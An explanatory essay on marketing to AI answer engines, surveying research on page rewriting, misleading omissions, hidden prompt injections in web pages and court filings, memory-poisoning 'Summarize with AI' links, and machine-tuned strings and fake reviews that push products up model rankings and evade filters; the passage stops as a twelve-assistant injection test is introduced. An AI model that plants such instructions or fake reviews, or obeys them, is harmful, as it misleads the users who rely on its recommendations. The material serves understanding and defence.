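# Helping with AI Marketing and Helping to Manipulate AI Systems: Where an Assistant Should Draw the Line

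## What does it mean to market to an AI system?

Marketing to an AI system means trying to influence how a chatbot or AI search tool answers when somebody asks it for a product, service or supplier. The practice developed around answer engines, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode that answer questions in prose using web pages they retrieve. People in the trade mostly call the practice generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Brands and agencies buy it from specialist companies, and some firms ask an AI assistant for help instead.

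The owner of a small firm that sells proposal-writing software to architects asks an assistant, "How do I get chatbots to recommend us?" The assistant could begin with unobjectionable advice, such as publishing clear prices, stating which file formats the product handles, and correcting the old page that still lists a discontinued plan. It could go on to write a comparison with rival products or a note asking customers for reviews. It could draft forum posts for the firm's employees, with or without their employer's name on them. It could write those posts in the voice of a satisfied architect who does not exist, or make up a figure for hours saved. It could also supply a line of white text on a white background, invisible to visitors, that instructs any AI system processing the page to rank the firm first.

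All of these answer the owner's question, and each one reaches a model as text. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, therefore treats helpful rewriting and hidden instructions as uses of a single channel. The owner has a fair reason to ask. In Sharma's study of 112 startups, which Martinez reviews, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when a question named them, but they came up in only 3.32% of queries that described a need without naming the product.

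### How an answer engine produces a recommendation

Suppose an architect with a staff of twelve asks an answer engine which software to use for writing bids. The engine may not search the web, since a model can also answer from what it learned in training. Martinez cites a measurement by Schulte and colleagues in which 57.8% of repeated ChatGPT runs never started a search.

When the engine does search, a model breaks the architect's question into several narrower searches, which seldom use the architect's own words. Google calls this technique query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds.

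In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) observed this stage. Every day for 90 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They did the same with 55 questions about proposal and business-development software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, which is very nearly the example firm's market. They then sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again through programming interfaces that report the searches behind each answer. On the home-internet questions, ChatGPT wrote about four keyword-style searches at a time and kept 43% of the user's words. It also wrote new searches each time, and those from two runs on the same day overlapped by 2.7%.

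The engine pools and ranks the pages that the searches return. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages for an average home-internet question and cited three of them. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked eleventh to twentieth. All 22,315 links it gave led to pages that its searches had returned.

It is less clear how closely this ranking resembles an ordinary search ranking. Google tells website owners that the AI features in its search engine rely on its core ranking systems. Yet Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for Gemini's own searches, even though Gemini uses Google Search. These statements may both be true, because the researchers tested a small Gemini model through a programming interface, while Google was describing features of its search page. Either way, a high Google ranking does not guarantee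 that an answer engine will use the software firm's pages.

Last, a model writes the answer. It receives the architect's question, the operator's standing instructions and passages from the selected pages as one long run of text, and from these it composes a reply with links to some of the pages. Martinez expresses the chance that an answer cites a given page as a product of three probabilities:

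P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

In a hypothetical example, the engine runs a search to answer half of architects' questions, retrieves the firm's page in a tenth of those searches, and cites the page one in every eight times it retrieves it. The page then appears in about 0.6% of answers. Rewriting the page well enough to double its citation rate would raise that to 1.25%.

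The formula covers only citations, but a firm may care more about being named, which also depends on the model's training. In the home-internet data, 46% of the times ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

### Where an outsider can act

A marketer cannot edit the model or ranking code of somebody else's answer engine, but can put text where the system will pick it up. In practice, this means the model's training data, the pages it retrieves, or the notes an assistant saves about its user.

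Marketing can also reach an AI system through its training data, but this is slow. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, and Google's guide for website owners confirms that its search models learn patterns from publicly accessible pages. What the web contained about a company at the time of training can affect the later steps. Chen and Koudas asked the models for recommendations with search switched off to see which brands they named. When ChatGPT's model named a brand for a question, ChatGPT included that brand in its searches for the question 67% of the time, against 11% for other brands. Small vendors tend to come up less often, though this depends on the model. The one behind ChatGPT named the tracked proposal-software vendors for 2 to 16% of the questions, while the one behind Gemini named them for 60 to 96%. A firm that publishes a page today must also wait for a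 later model, and it can't know whether the page was used to train it.

Retrieved pages can affect answers much faster, since an engine can use a page as soon as it can find it. The page need not belong to the firm, because answer engines also draw on forums, review sites, trade magazines and videos. In the proposal-software market, when ChatGPT cited a third party's page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer named that vendor were almost 40 times higher. Chen and Koudas present this only as a correlation, but it explains why a marketing adviser would look beyond the firm's own website.

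Saved memory affects one person at a time. Some assistants keep notes between conversations and give them to the model later, so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. A planted note saying that a user trusts a certain vendor could tilt later recommendations to that user, even though the assistant retrieves no page and the user has no link to inspect. Microsoft reported finding hidden prompts that plant such notes behind "Summarize with AI" links, and calls the practice recommendation poisoning. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this incident as one reason for concern about the whole trade.

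### What the practices are called

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the older practice of making pages rank well in search results. Practitioners adapt a page to the signals search engines use to rank results, such as keywords, links from other sites and visitor behaviour, and judge success by whether the page moves up.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) tries to get a page or brand into the AI's answer itself. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) traces the name to a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues released in November 2023. Practitioners add statistics and attributed sources to a page, seek coverage and reviews on other people's pages, and let the engines' crawlers in. People disagree about how much of this is new. In a guide announced in May, Google (2026) argues that optimising for AI answers is still SEO and that many of the special tricks do nothing in its search engine. GEO vendors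 have an interest in the opposite view, but Google has an interest too, since it would rather nobody tuned pages to its models.

Source seeding means publishing content in places that answer engines draw on, to change their answers. Wen and colleagues describe GEO companies that repeatedly ask the engines similar questions, note which sites the answers cite, and then distribute posts accordingly on outside platforms such as Reddit. Seeding may be honest about its origin, as when a founder answers a forum question under her own name, or deceptive, as when an agency posts as ten invented customers.

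Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system will read, where the system may follow it as an instruction. It can work because a model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as one continuous text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words have the operator's authority. Wen and colleagues use the example "always recommend X", which is addressed only to the AI system and contains no fact about X that an architect could use.

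### Who has a stake in the answer

Wen and colleagues give the example of a shopper who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair and a chair retailer that has hired a GEO company to get it mentioned in the reply. When the software firm asks an assistant for help, the assistant takes on the GEO company's role.

The client is the firm, which wants customers and may well have a good product that the engines overlook. The assistant is the AI model the client asks for help, and its developer sets rules about what it may do. The target system is the AI system whose answers the client wants to influence. Its operator wants those answers to be good enough that people keep coming back. The assistant and the target can be the same product, as when the firm's owner asks ChatGPT how to get into ChatGPT's answers.

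The target system's users, like the architect with twelve staff, want sound advice. They are not part of the firm's conversation with the assistant and will probably never learn of it. The firm's competitors are absent too, although one of them may lose its place in an answer that names only three products.

### From a list to a recommendation

Businesses have courted search engines for decades, but answer engines raise a question that SEO did not settle, partly because they change what the reader sees. When the architect searches for bid-writing software, a results page shows her a column of links, with labels on the paid ones and more pages behind. She can see that rivals exist and skip the top result if it looks like a sales pitch. An answer engine may instead compare the products before she sees any of them and tell her that one suits a practice of her size. In the home-internet data,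 26 pages were consulted and only three were cited, so the other 23 stayed out of the reader's view.

Wen and colleagues describe this as a loss of contestability, the ability of the people affected to understand and challenge how a system selected its recommendations. They argue that asking the engine to justify its answer does not restore contestability, because the same hidden process produces both the answer and the justification. They also consider the objection that citations let readers trace the evidence much as search results do, but reply that citations link only to the sources the engine selected, not to those it left out.

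The objection still has some force. Search engines never published their ranking formulas, and many searchers never look past the first few links, so the difference is one of degree. But a list of search results shows what came second and labels paid placements, whereas a seeded forum post reaches the architect as evidence in someone else's summary.

AI answers are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone who suspected manipulation of a search ranking could run the same search and look at the results. But when ChatGPT was asked the same question twice in one day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%, so a competitor who sees a suspicious recommendation may be unable to reproduce it.

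AI products have large audiences. OpenAI says about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, the Polish trade outlet Press.pl reported in autumn 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. In May, according to Cai (2026), Google counted 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, and about one billion for AI Mode. These totals include people who use the products for any purpose, so they don't show how many use them for shopping. A 2025 Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, cited by Wen and colleagues, found that 39% used AI to discover products or for related tasks.

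According to Wen and colleagues, honest and dishonest practitioners of GEO have the same goal but differ in what they are willing to do to reach it. Every client who asks for help with GEO hopes to influence an AI system, so an assistant can't sort requests by whether the client has that aim. The open questions are which methods an assistant should help with when all it knows about the client is a few typed lines, and what it owes the architect, who will read the result but has no say in how it was produced.

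## What honest optimisation works, and does it make answers worse?

Much of the advice now sold as GEO goes back to one experiment. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, assembled 10,000 questions and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. For each question in a test set of 1,000, they had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations from those five pages. They then picked one page at random, had a model rewrite it, and generated the answer again to see whether more of the answer drew on that page.

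Their main measure credits a page with the words in every sentence that cites it, and gives early sentences more weight:

visibility = sum over citing sentences of (words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 41% as much as the first. The researchers scaled the scores of the five pages to add up to 100, so one page's score can rise only if the combined score of the others falls.

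An unedited page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised that to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics gave 25.2, smoothing the prose 24.7, and citing sources 24.6. A more authoritative tone made little difference, and stuffing the page with words from the question, an old SEO habit, lowered the score to 17.7. The gain of about 40% is in a page's share of the answer when the model has already been given that page, but Martinez observes that people often repeat the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

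Pages that Google ranked low gained the most. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. They took this as good news for small websites, which struggle to get the links and reputation that search engines reward.

It is less clear that the winning methods were honest. A model added the statistics and quotations, and nobody required them to be true. In one published example, it added a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to an article about robots at work. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, later applied the statistics method to descriptions of 80 fictional products and compared the results with the specifications. Their checker flagged all 80 for unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". This is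 unsurprising, because the standard prompt for the method allows hypothetical data. The proposal-software firm can use the honest version if it has measured the hours its customers save, but the original experiment doesn't show how well true figures alone would have done.

### Being found matters more than being polished

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) provided the main correction. It tested nine rewriting methods in six areas, from Amazon products to news questions, and measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. Of the 54 combinations, three showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics to a page moved it down by half a place on ordinary web questions.

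Moving a page to the top of the material given to the model worked far better than rewriting the page. For retail products, it raised the page by 2.77 places in the answer, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier results to the measure used, since a page can fill more of an answer without appearing sooner. That can only be part of the explanation, because the position-adjusted scores in the earlier results also rose.

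This fits what Chen and Koudas saw in ChatGPT, which strongly favoured the pages it had ranked first. Martinez concludes that rewriting a page to get it cited can make it harder to retrieve, and that no technique in the 45 studies has a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page.

Small gains are also hard to tell from noise, because an engine's sources change so much from one run to the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the uncertainty interval around a website's share of citations in SearchGPT was commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide. If a consultant shows the software firm a three-point rise after one round of edits, that is weak evidence that the edits worked.

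Google's guide, too, is mostly about being found. It tells website owners to make sure Google's crawler can reach and index their pages, to cut duplicate content, and to keep their product feeds and business profiles current. Above all, it recommends material that nobody else could have written. Its example is a homebuyer's account of waiving an inspection, with a look inside the sewer line, rather than "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers".

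The guide also names five things that owners can ignore:

- special files for AI systems, such as llms.txt, a plain-text summary of a site written for language models
- breaking pages into small chunks
- rewriting text just for AI systems
- seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites
- fussing over structured data, the machine-readable labels in a page's code

Producing a separate page for every way of phrasing a question, in order to manipulate rankings, goes further and breaches Google's spam policy.

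All of this advice carries the qualification "for Google Search". Manic, in *What Google's New AI Guide Actually Debunks. And What It Doesn't*, points out that a tactic can be useless in Search and still help with AI agents. He has a stake in this distinction because he advises companies on preparing their sites for agents, but the distinction is real. According to Google's guide, browser agents may read a page through screenshots, its underlying code and the labels meant for screen readers. According to TechWyse's *Google Publishes First Official AI Search Optimization Guide*, Google's Chrome team began auditing sites for llms.txt after the search team called the file unnecessary.

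Puerto and colleagues' tests also offer a little experimental support. Their best method was a summary placed at the top of the page, modelled on llms.txt. It helped retail products and video games with GPT-4o-mini but had no measurable effect with Claude 3.5 Haiku. An assistant can fairly tell the software firm that such a file is cheap to produce and harmless, doesn't affect Google's search results, and has unknown value elsewhere.

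### What happens when a model rewrites the listing

Shopping is a clearer test of rewriting because the output is an ordered list of competing products. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) built 13,746 shopping requests from posts on a Reddit forum about durable goods. The requests average 59 words and include budgets, past disappointments and particular needs. The team matched each request with ten Amazon listings and had five models rank them: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of 2,000 test requests, the team rewrote one randomly chosen listing and recorded how many places it moved.

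They first asked chatbots, in one sentence, to optimise the description so that a language model would rank it higher, as a busy seller would. Averaged over the five ranking models, rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude gained 0.56 and 0.57 of a place, while those by GPT-4o-mini lost 0.36.

The next test had GPT-4.1 do the rewriting with fifteen hand-written heuristics of the kind found in marketing guides. Only four did better than the one-sentence request, which averaged −0.03 places with that model. These were imitating the format of a chatbot's answer, adding a list of questions and answers, stressing advantages over rivals, and using headings and bullets. The best of them gained 0.14 of a place. Writing like an advertisement lowered the ranking by nearly two places, and a short story about the product, included as a deliberately bad idea, lowered it by more than four.

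The researchers then automated the search for a better prompt. In each round, the rewriter applied the current prompt to a batch of listings and four models ranked the results. Another model read the scores and the history of earlier attempts, then proposed a revised prompt. After twenty rounds, the researchers kept the prompt that did best on separate validation data. They repeated the search starting from each of the fifteen heuristics and scored each final prompt on the five ranking models. Scores improved in 63 of the 75 combinations, including many with the two models not used in the search.

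The fifteen prompts started out very different but ended up with similar instructions to write text that matches what buyers are likely to ask, uses relevant keywords, is easy to scan, and stays faithful to the original facts. Three volunteers checked 100 rewrites from one of the prompts and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness. The instruction to use keywords seems to conflict with Google's advice that nobody needs to write in a special way for AI, but Bagga and colleagues were testing models that rank a fixed list of ten items, while Google was describing a whole search engine.

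None of these gains is large. The best optimised prompt improved rankings by an average of about 0.29 of a place across the five ranking models, roughly half the gain GPT-5 achieved with the one-sentence request, so a seller with a capable assistant may not need a specially optimised prompt.

Bagga and colleagues also tested whether sellers could do better by cheating. The ranking models already had an instruction to demote descriptions that looked manipulative and list them as questionable. The researchers tried fourteen manipulative prompts, and the rewrites that drew more flags generally ranked worse. They then used the optimiser to search for manipulation that would escape notice. One starting prompt called for extreme superlatives, and its rewrites were all flagged and lost 4.14 places on GPT-5. By the end of optimisation, the prompt was producing sober, factual prose that drew few flags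 and gained 0.52 places.

The researchers conclude that, with this defence in place, the gains reflect better content. The result is encouraging, but the ranking models were given only the listings, so they could assess only whether a description looked manipulative. A false claim in a neutral tone might pass, as might a description that omits a fact the buyer needed. The study measured rank, which the researchers say does not establish that shoppers are better off.

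### Can a page mislead without saying anything false?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested whether rewritten pages lead shopping agents to recommend worse products. They wrote 600 requests covering AI meeting transcription tools, baby monitors, backpacks, air purifiers, headphones and office chairs. ChatGPT's shopping research feature supplied candidate products and sources for each request. GPT-5.5 then worked out which requirements were essential and how well each product met them. The researchers hid this answer key from the models under test.

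For every request, they chose three products other than the best one. They rewrote one seller-controlled page for one of these products at a time and left the other sources truthful. Each rewrite used the same ten-line layout. The truthful version kept the supported claims and the drawback that mattered to the buyer. The 22 kinds of misleading version combined tactics such as claiming a feature the product lacks, omitting a limitation, adding a lot of irrelevant praise, or presenting a seller's page as an independent guide.

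The table gives the share of cases in which the agent put the weaker product among its top three. The last column averages the results for the eight kinds of misleading page that the researchers considered realistic.

| Model | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Misleading rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% |

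Truthful rewriting barely helped products that did not suit the buyer, and it may have improved the advice. The share of top recommendations that broke one of the buyer's essential requirements fell from 22.7% to 16.9% with Gemma and from 30.5% to 24.2% with Qwen. With Devstral it rose slightly, by less than the margin of error.

Misleading rewrites made answers much worse. In the worst case, when Devstral read a page that combined all the tactics, the weaker product appeared 83.2 percentage points more often than with the truthful version. The best product usually stayed in the top three, so the shopper would still have seen it, but often below a product that failed an essential requirement.

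Whether honest optimisation makes answers worse depends on what the misleading pages contained. One was a question-and-answer page that buried the product's limitation and used prominent formatting, which need not involve a false sentence. It put the weaker product in the top three in 80.8% of cases with Gemma, 80.6% with Qwen and 88.9% with Devstral. A checklist that falsely claimed the product met the requirement did so less often, at 75.4%, 76.1% and 84.2%, so burying a drawback misled these agents at least as much as lying about it.

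Suppose the proposal software exports to the file format that most architects use, but only on its most expensive plan. The owner asks the assistant for a tidier product page, and the assistant writes "exports to all major formats" and drops the footnote about the plan. The wording is defensible, but the architect with twelve staff, who asked an answer engine for something affordable with that export, gets a recommendation she can't use. An engine that has read such a confident page may not look for the missing condition, though a human reader might have.

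In a closer analysis of Gemma's answers, the weaker product reached the top three in 92.8% of cases where the agent had overlooked its deficiency, and still did so in 58.6% of cases where the agent had recognised it. The best defence was to make the agent check each important claim against the supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking. This cut Qwen's rate to 39.1%, still several times the truthful figure.

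These percentages may not hold for ChatGPT or Gemini, because the three models in the table are of moderate size and the researchers gave them the pages directly, so misleading pages did not have to outrank others to be found. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed much the same pattern, with 4.6% after truthful rewriting and 72.6% after misleading rewriting. The difference between truthful and misleading pages is more reliable than the exact percentages, because Wen, Liu and colleagues kept layout and length nearly constant.

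### If every seller does it

Even truthful rewriting could waste every vendor's money. If all the proposal-software vendors pay for better-worded pages, an answer that names three of them will still have room for only three. Puerto and colleagues simulated this by having more and more of the competing pages adopt the same method. Early adopters gained, but the gain shrank with each new adopter and approached zero when all of them had joined. Vendors still can't safely stop, because any vendor that stops alone falls behind the others.

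Repeated optimisation may also make the pages themselves worse. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulated five rounds in which a seller rewrote its pages to win citations and the answer engine responded with warnings against manipulation. The seller used AutoGEO, a rewriting method from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), a paper that scored the usefulness of answers as well as the visibility of pages. As the rounds went on, unsupported claims piled up, and both page quality and answer usefulness fell below their levels with no optimisation.

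Their mathematical model suggests why an engine may not simply penalise manipulative pages. Good pages and manipulative ones often share surface features, such as headings, figures and a confident tone. The more closely those features correlate with real quality, the more a penalty on them harms useful pages, so the engine's best penalty gets weaker and, past a certain point, is zero.

The usual reply to the arms-race worry is that clearer pages help readers whichever product ranks first. Experiments on rank can't refute this because rank is zero-sum: if all ten listings in a ranking became twice as informative, the average gain in rank would still be zero. Testing the reply requires measuring the quality of the advice, and on that measure the truthful rewrites in SafeGEO give it modest support. None of these studies followed real shoppers to see whether they ended up with better products.

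Xu and colleagues propose to reward the useful part of the work. Their engine compares a page before and after rewriting and counts the facts that the new version makes easier to find and the old version supports. It then subtracts a capped credit for those facts from the page's suspicion score:

new score = suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of supported facts)

Here λ sets the strength of the reward, and pages with lower scores appear earlier in the material the engine reads. In the paper's example, a page for earphones earns credit for bringing forward their battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for calling them "industry-leading". Across three sets of questions, this scheme beat the best rival defence by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful. An obvious gap is that the scheme treats the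 old page as true, so a seller who lied from the start would still earn the credit.

An assistant that many competing vendors consult can make the same distinction. If it only polishes their wording, their gains will largely cancel out. Getting each of them to publish prices, file formats and the limits of the cheaper plans may not change the ranking much either, but it lets the architect find out which products she can afford.

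## How do hidden instructions and machine-tuned text steer a recommendation?

A seller can also try to interfere with how the model chooses. The simplest way is to place an instruction where the model will read it, which takes one sentence and no technical skill. Another way is to have a program try many small changes to a product's description and keep those that make a model rank the product higher. This requires a model to test against, but the finished text is harder to recognise because it may contain no instruction.

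### Instructions planted in a page

The line of white text that the software firm might hide on its page is a prompt injection. The architect wouldn't see it if she opened the page, but an engine that extracts the page's text picks it up whatever its colour. If the model follows the instruction, she gets a favourable recommendation with no sign of what prompted it.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried this on commercial systems by building 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets and hiding instructions in some of them. They asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search tool, to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Adding an instruction to an invented camera's page raised the camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the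 real cameras. When only invented cameras competed, Copilot recommended two comparable ones every time. After an instruction was added to one camera's page, Copilot started leaving the other out, so it recommended the camera with the instruction 2.5 times as often.

The instruction does not have to be on the page that benefits from it. In another test, the researchers put it on one news page to promote a different outlet, so a competitor who inspected the promoted page would have found nothing wrong. The instruction worked on Bing in at most a quarter of trials, but in 80% of the successes Copilot never mentioned the page that carried it.

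The invented pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers had to tell the engine to look at their website. In one test, they avoided this problem by using two real pages about their own laboratory that already ranked in the top five results for its name. One page had a footnote that claimed to be the only reliable source about the lab, and it affected Copilot, Perplexity and GPT-4o. The team reported its findings to the companies in March 2024 and Microsoft added protections, so the percentages come from systems that have since changed.

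The experiment on competition will probably stay relevant longer. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the product pages carried hidden instructions. A seller did better by planting an instruction, however many rivals had already done so. Yet when all of them did it, the engines recommended the products less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several instructions. When every vendor rewrites its page honestly, the gains in rank roughly cancel out, but when every vendor plants instructions, they all lose and the architect may get no recommendation.

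### Hidden instructions outside marketing

Academics have also used hidden instructions. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning ruled that planting such an instruction to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with a language model. They compared the authors to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take it. They did accept hidden text meant to catch reviewers using AI, so they objected to seeking a good review by stealth rather than to hidden text itself.

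Courts face a similar problem. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned in 2025 that an AI tool summarising a legal brief might follow instructions that a judge reading the same brief would never see. He argued that this would undermine a system in which each side is supposed to make its case openly. An August 2026 story in Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive quotes his warning. The story is about a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught. Lawyers who tested hidden text on AI models found that some models exposed it quickly and others did not.

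### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Hidden text on a page can affect an answer only when the engine retrieves that page, but a note planted in an assistant's memory lasts longer. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a study of planting such notes, which is called recommendation poisoning.

A visitor to a company's blog clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI". It opens her own assistant with a prefilled message that contains instructions to summarize the article and then remember the company as a trusted source. She gets her summary, and the assistant may also save the note about the company.

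Unlike white text on a web page, this planted request arrives as part of the user's own message, so a defence that tells the model to distrust web pages may not catch it. The assistant has to work out that the user didn't write the message and probably didn't read it.

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that the effect can last because an assistant's memory enters the model's input as trusted context. A planted note therefore affects every request that recalls it while it remains stored. The same paper describes DrunkAgent, an earlier attack on a shopping system that needed no click. A seller's product description contained instructions that made the system's AI agent save a promotional line in its memory, and the line kept promoting the product in later recommendations.

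Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Every company was a real business, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts were instructions to treat the company as an authority on a subject. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

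The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools. One is CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, a news report on the study, names another, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. A company can install such a tool without writing the instruction, and perhaps without reading it. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, the method's inventor, Yesilyurt (2025), publicly pitched it to marketers who were losing search traffic and claimed that it was working.

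Microsoft's study shows that ordinary companies, with no record as hackers, have used buttons to try to save notes promoting themselves in other people's assistants. It doesn't establish whether the attempts worked. The researchers counted attempts but give no figures for how often an assistant saved a note or how often a saved note changed a recommendation, saying only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Their story of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The links they studied were collected from email, so they can't show how common the buttons are on the web, although Microsoft, which sells security software, considers the practice widespread.

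Microsoft says its Copilot assistant now blocks known patterns of injected prompts, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets people view and delete saved memories. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also published searches that security teams can run to find the links in their organisation's email and chat. Search Engine Journal said it was unclear whether AI platforms would penalise the companies involved.

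### Text tuned against a model

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, showed that a product description can change a ranking without saying anything intelligible. They gave Llama-2, a model anyone could download, a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended a machine that cost $199. The researchers added a string of filler characters to its description and had an algorithm change the string piece by piece. The algorithm looked for changes that lowered this quantity:

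loss = −log P(the answer begins with the chosen product)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to put the product first. Within 100 rounds, the $199 machine went from unlisted to the top of the list, and it came first in most of 200 test answers. In one published answer, the model ranked it above a $59 machine and called both "relatively inexpensive". The string had distorted the explanation as well as the ranking, so a shopper who asked for reasons would have been misled.

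When the researchers shuffled the ten products, the string improved the machine's position in only about 40% of trials and mostly made no difference in the rest. For a cheaper machine that usually came second, a string tuned on one fixed order was about as likely to lower its position as to raise it. Tuning on shuffled lists made the effect more reliable. The algorithm also needed access to the model's internal calculations, which the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini don't provide, and the string it produced was gibberish that any shopper would notice.

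*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) presents a method for replacing the gibberish with text tuned to raise a product's ranking while still reading naturally and being hard to flag. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, then developed a method that doesn't require access to the model's internals. They collected 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories, with the top ten search results for each, and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 to rank them. In every trial, they tried to promote the product that came last in the search results.

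The researchers used three kinds of added text. The first was a string of nonsense tuned on a small open model and then tried on the large ones. The second imitated a shopper reasoning toward choosing the product, and the third imitated a customer review. For the two readable kinds, one model wrote a draft, the target model ranked the ten products with the draft attached, and an optimising model revised the draft if the product didn't rank high enough. This took three to five rounds on average and cost between one and six cents per product.

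The last-placed product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6%, and first place in 80.3% when the best kind of text for each case was added. Without added text, it never reached the top five. The table shows GPT-4o's results for home and kitchen products. The filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. The last column comes from 20 people who judged samples of each kind of text.

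| Added text | Product ranked first | Ranked first despite the filter | People who judged the text manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not tested | 12.0% |
| Nonsense string | 33.0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Imitated reasoning | 81.0% | 3.5% | 62.1% |
| Imitated review | 79.0% | 72.5% | 18.4% |

The filter worked against nonsense and most of the imitated reasoning, but it had little effect on the reviews. Filtering for tell-tale phrases cut the reviews' first-place rate to 56.0%, and limiting the length of a listing cut it to 62.0%. Text developed on GPT-4o also worked on other models. Reviews developed on GPT-4o took first place in 68.0% of trials on Gemini and 58.0% on Grok, though reviews tuned on those models did better.

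People and filters missed the reviews because they are old-fashioned fake testimonials. One published example, for an air fryer, describes six months of testing, burnt batches in other machines and a picky teenager won over by the chicken wings. It also calls a named rival overrated. A model invented all of it. The experiment didn't include a truthful version, so it can't separate the effect of the invented experience from that of a long, confident comparison that favours one product. These reviews were by far the hardest text to catch, and a machine wrote each one for a few cents and tested it until it worked.

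Jin and colleagues present the method partly as a remedy for small businesses. They argue that answer engines mostly keep the order in which search returns the products, and describe this with a simple model:

log P(product ranked first) = relevance of its text − λ × its position in the search results + constant

Here λ measures how much each further place counts against a product. If λ were 0.5, the first product would be about 90 times as likely to be ranked first as an equally relevant one in tenth place. A small seller stuck in tenth place has a legitimate complaint, but a large brand can spend six cents too, and search order still matters when everyone does. In a test of three listings with different kinds of tuned text (a fake review, imitated reasoning and nonsense), the product with the fake review won 71 to 75% of trials when it was listed first and 27 to 30% when it was listed last.

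The success rates should be read with some caution. The researchers gave saved Amazon listings to the models through programming interfaces, so none of the text had to get through a live search engine or Amazon's checks on reviews. The models are also old now. The researchers tested text filters as defences, but not a warning to the ranking model like the one Bagga and colleagues used.

### How well do current systems resist?

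The most recent public test of hidden instructions is *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, published by the trade outlet Search Engine World. Andre Alpar made up a pair of wireless earbuds and posted a fake review of them on a small website. The page contained off-screen instructions for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and end their answers with a unique code. In June 2026, Alpar pasted a link to the page into twelve consumer assistants and asked each one whether there was anything to know before buying. He used server logs to see which assistants had fetched the page, and the code to see which had followed the instructions.

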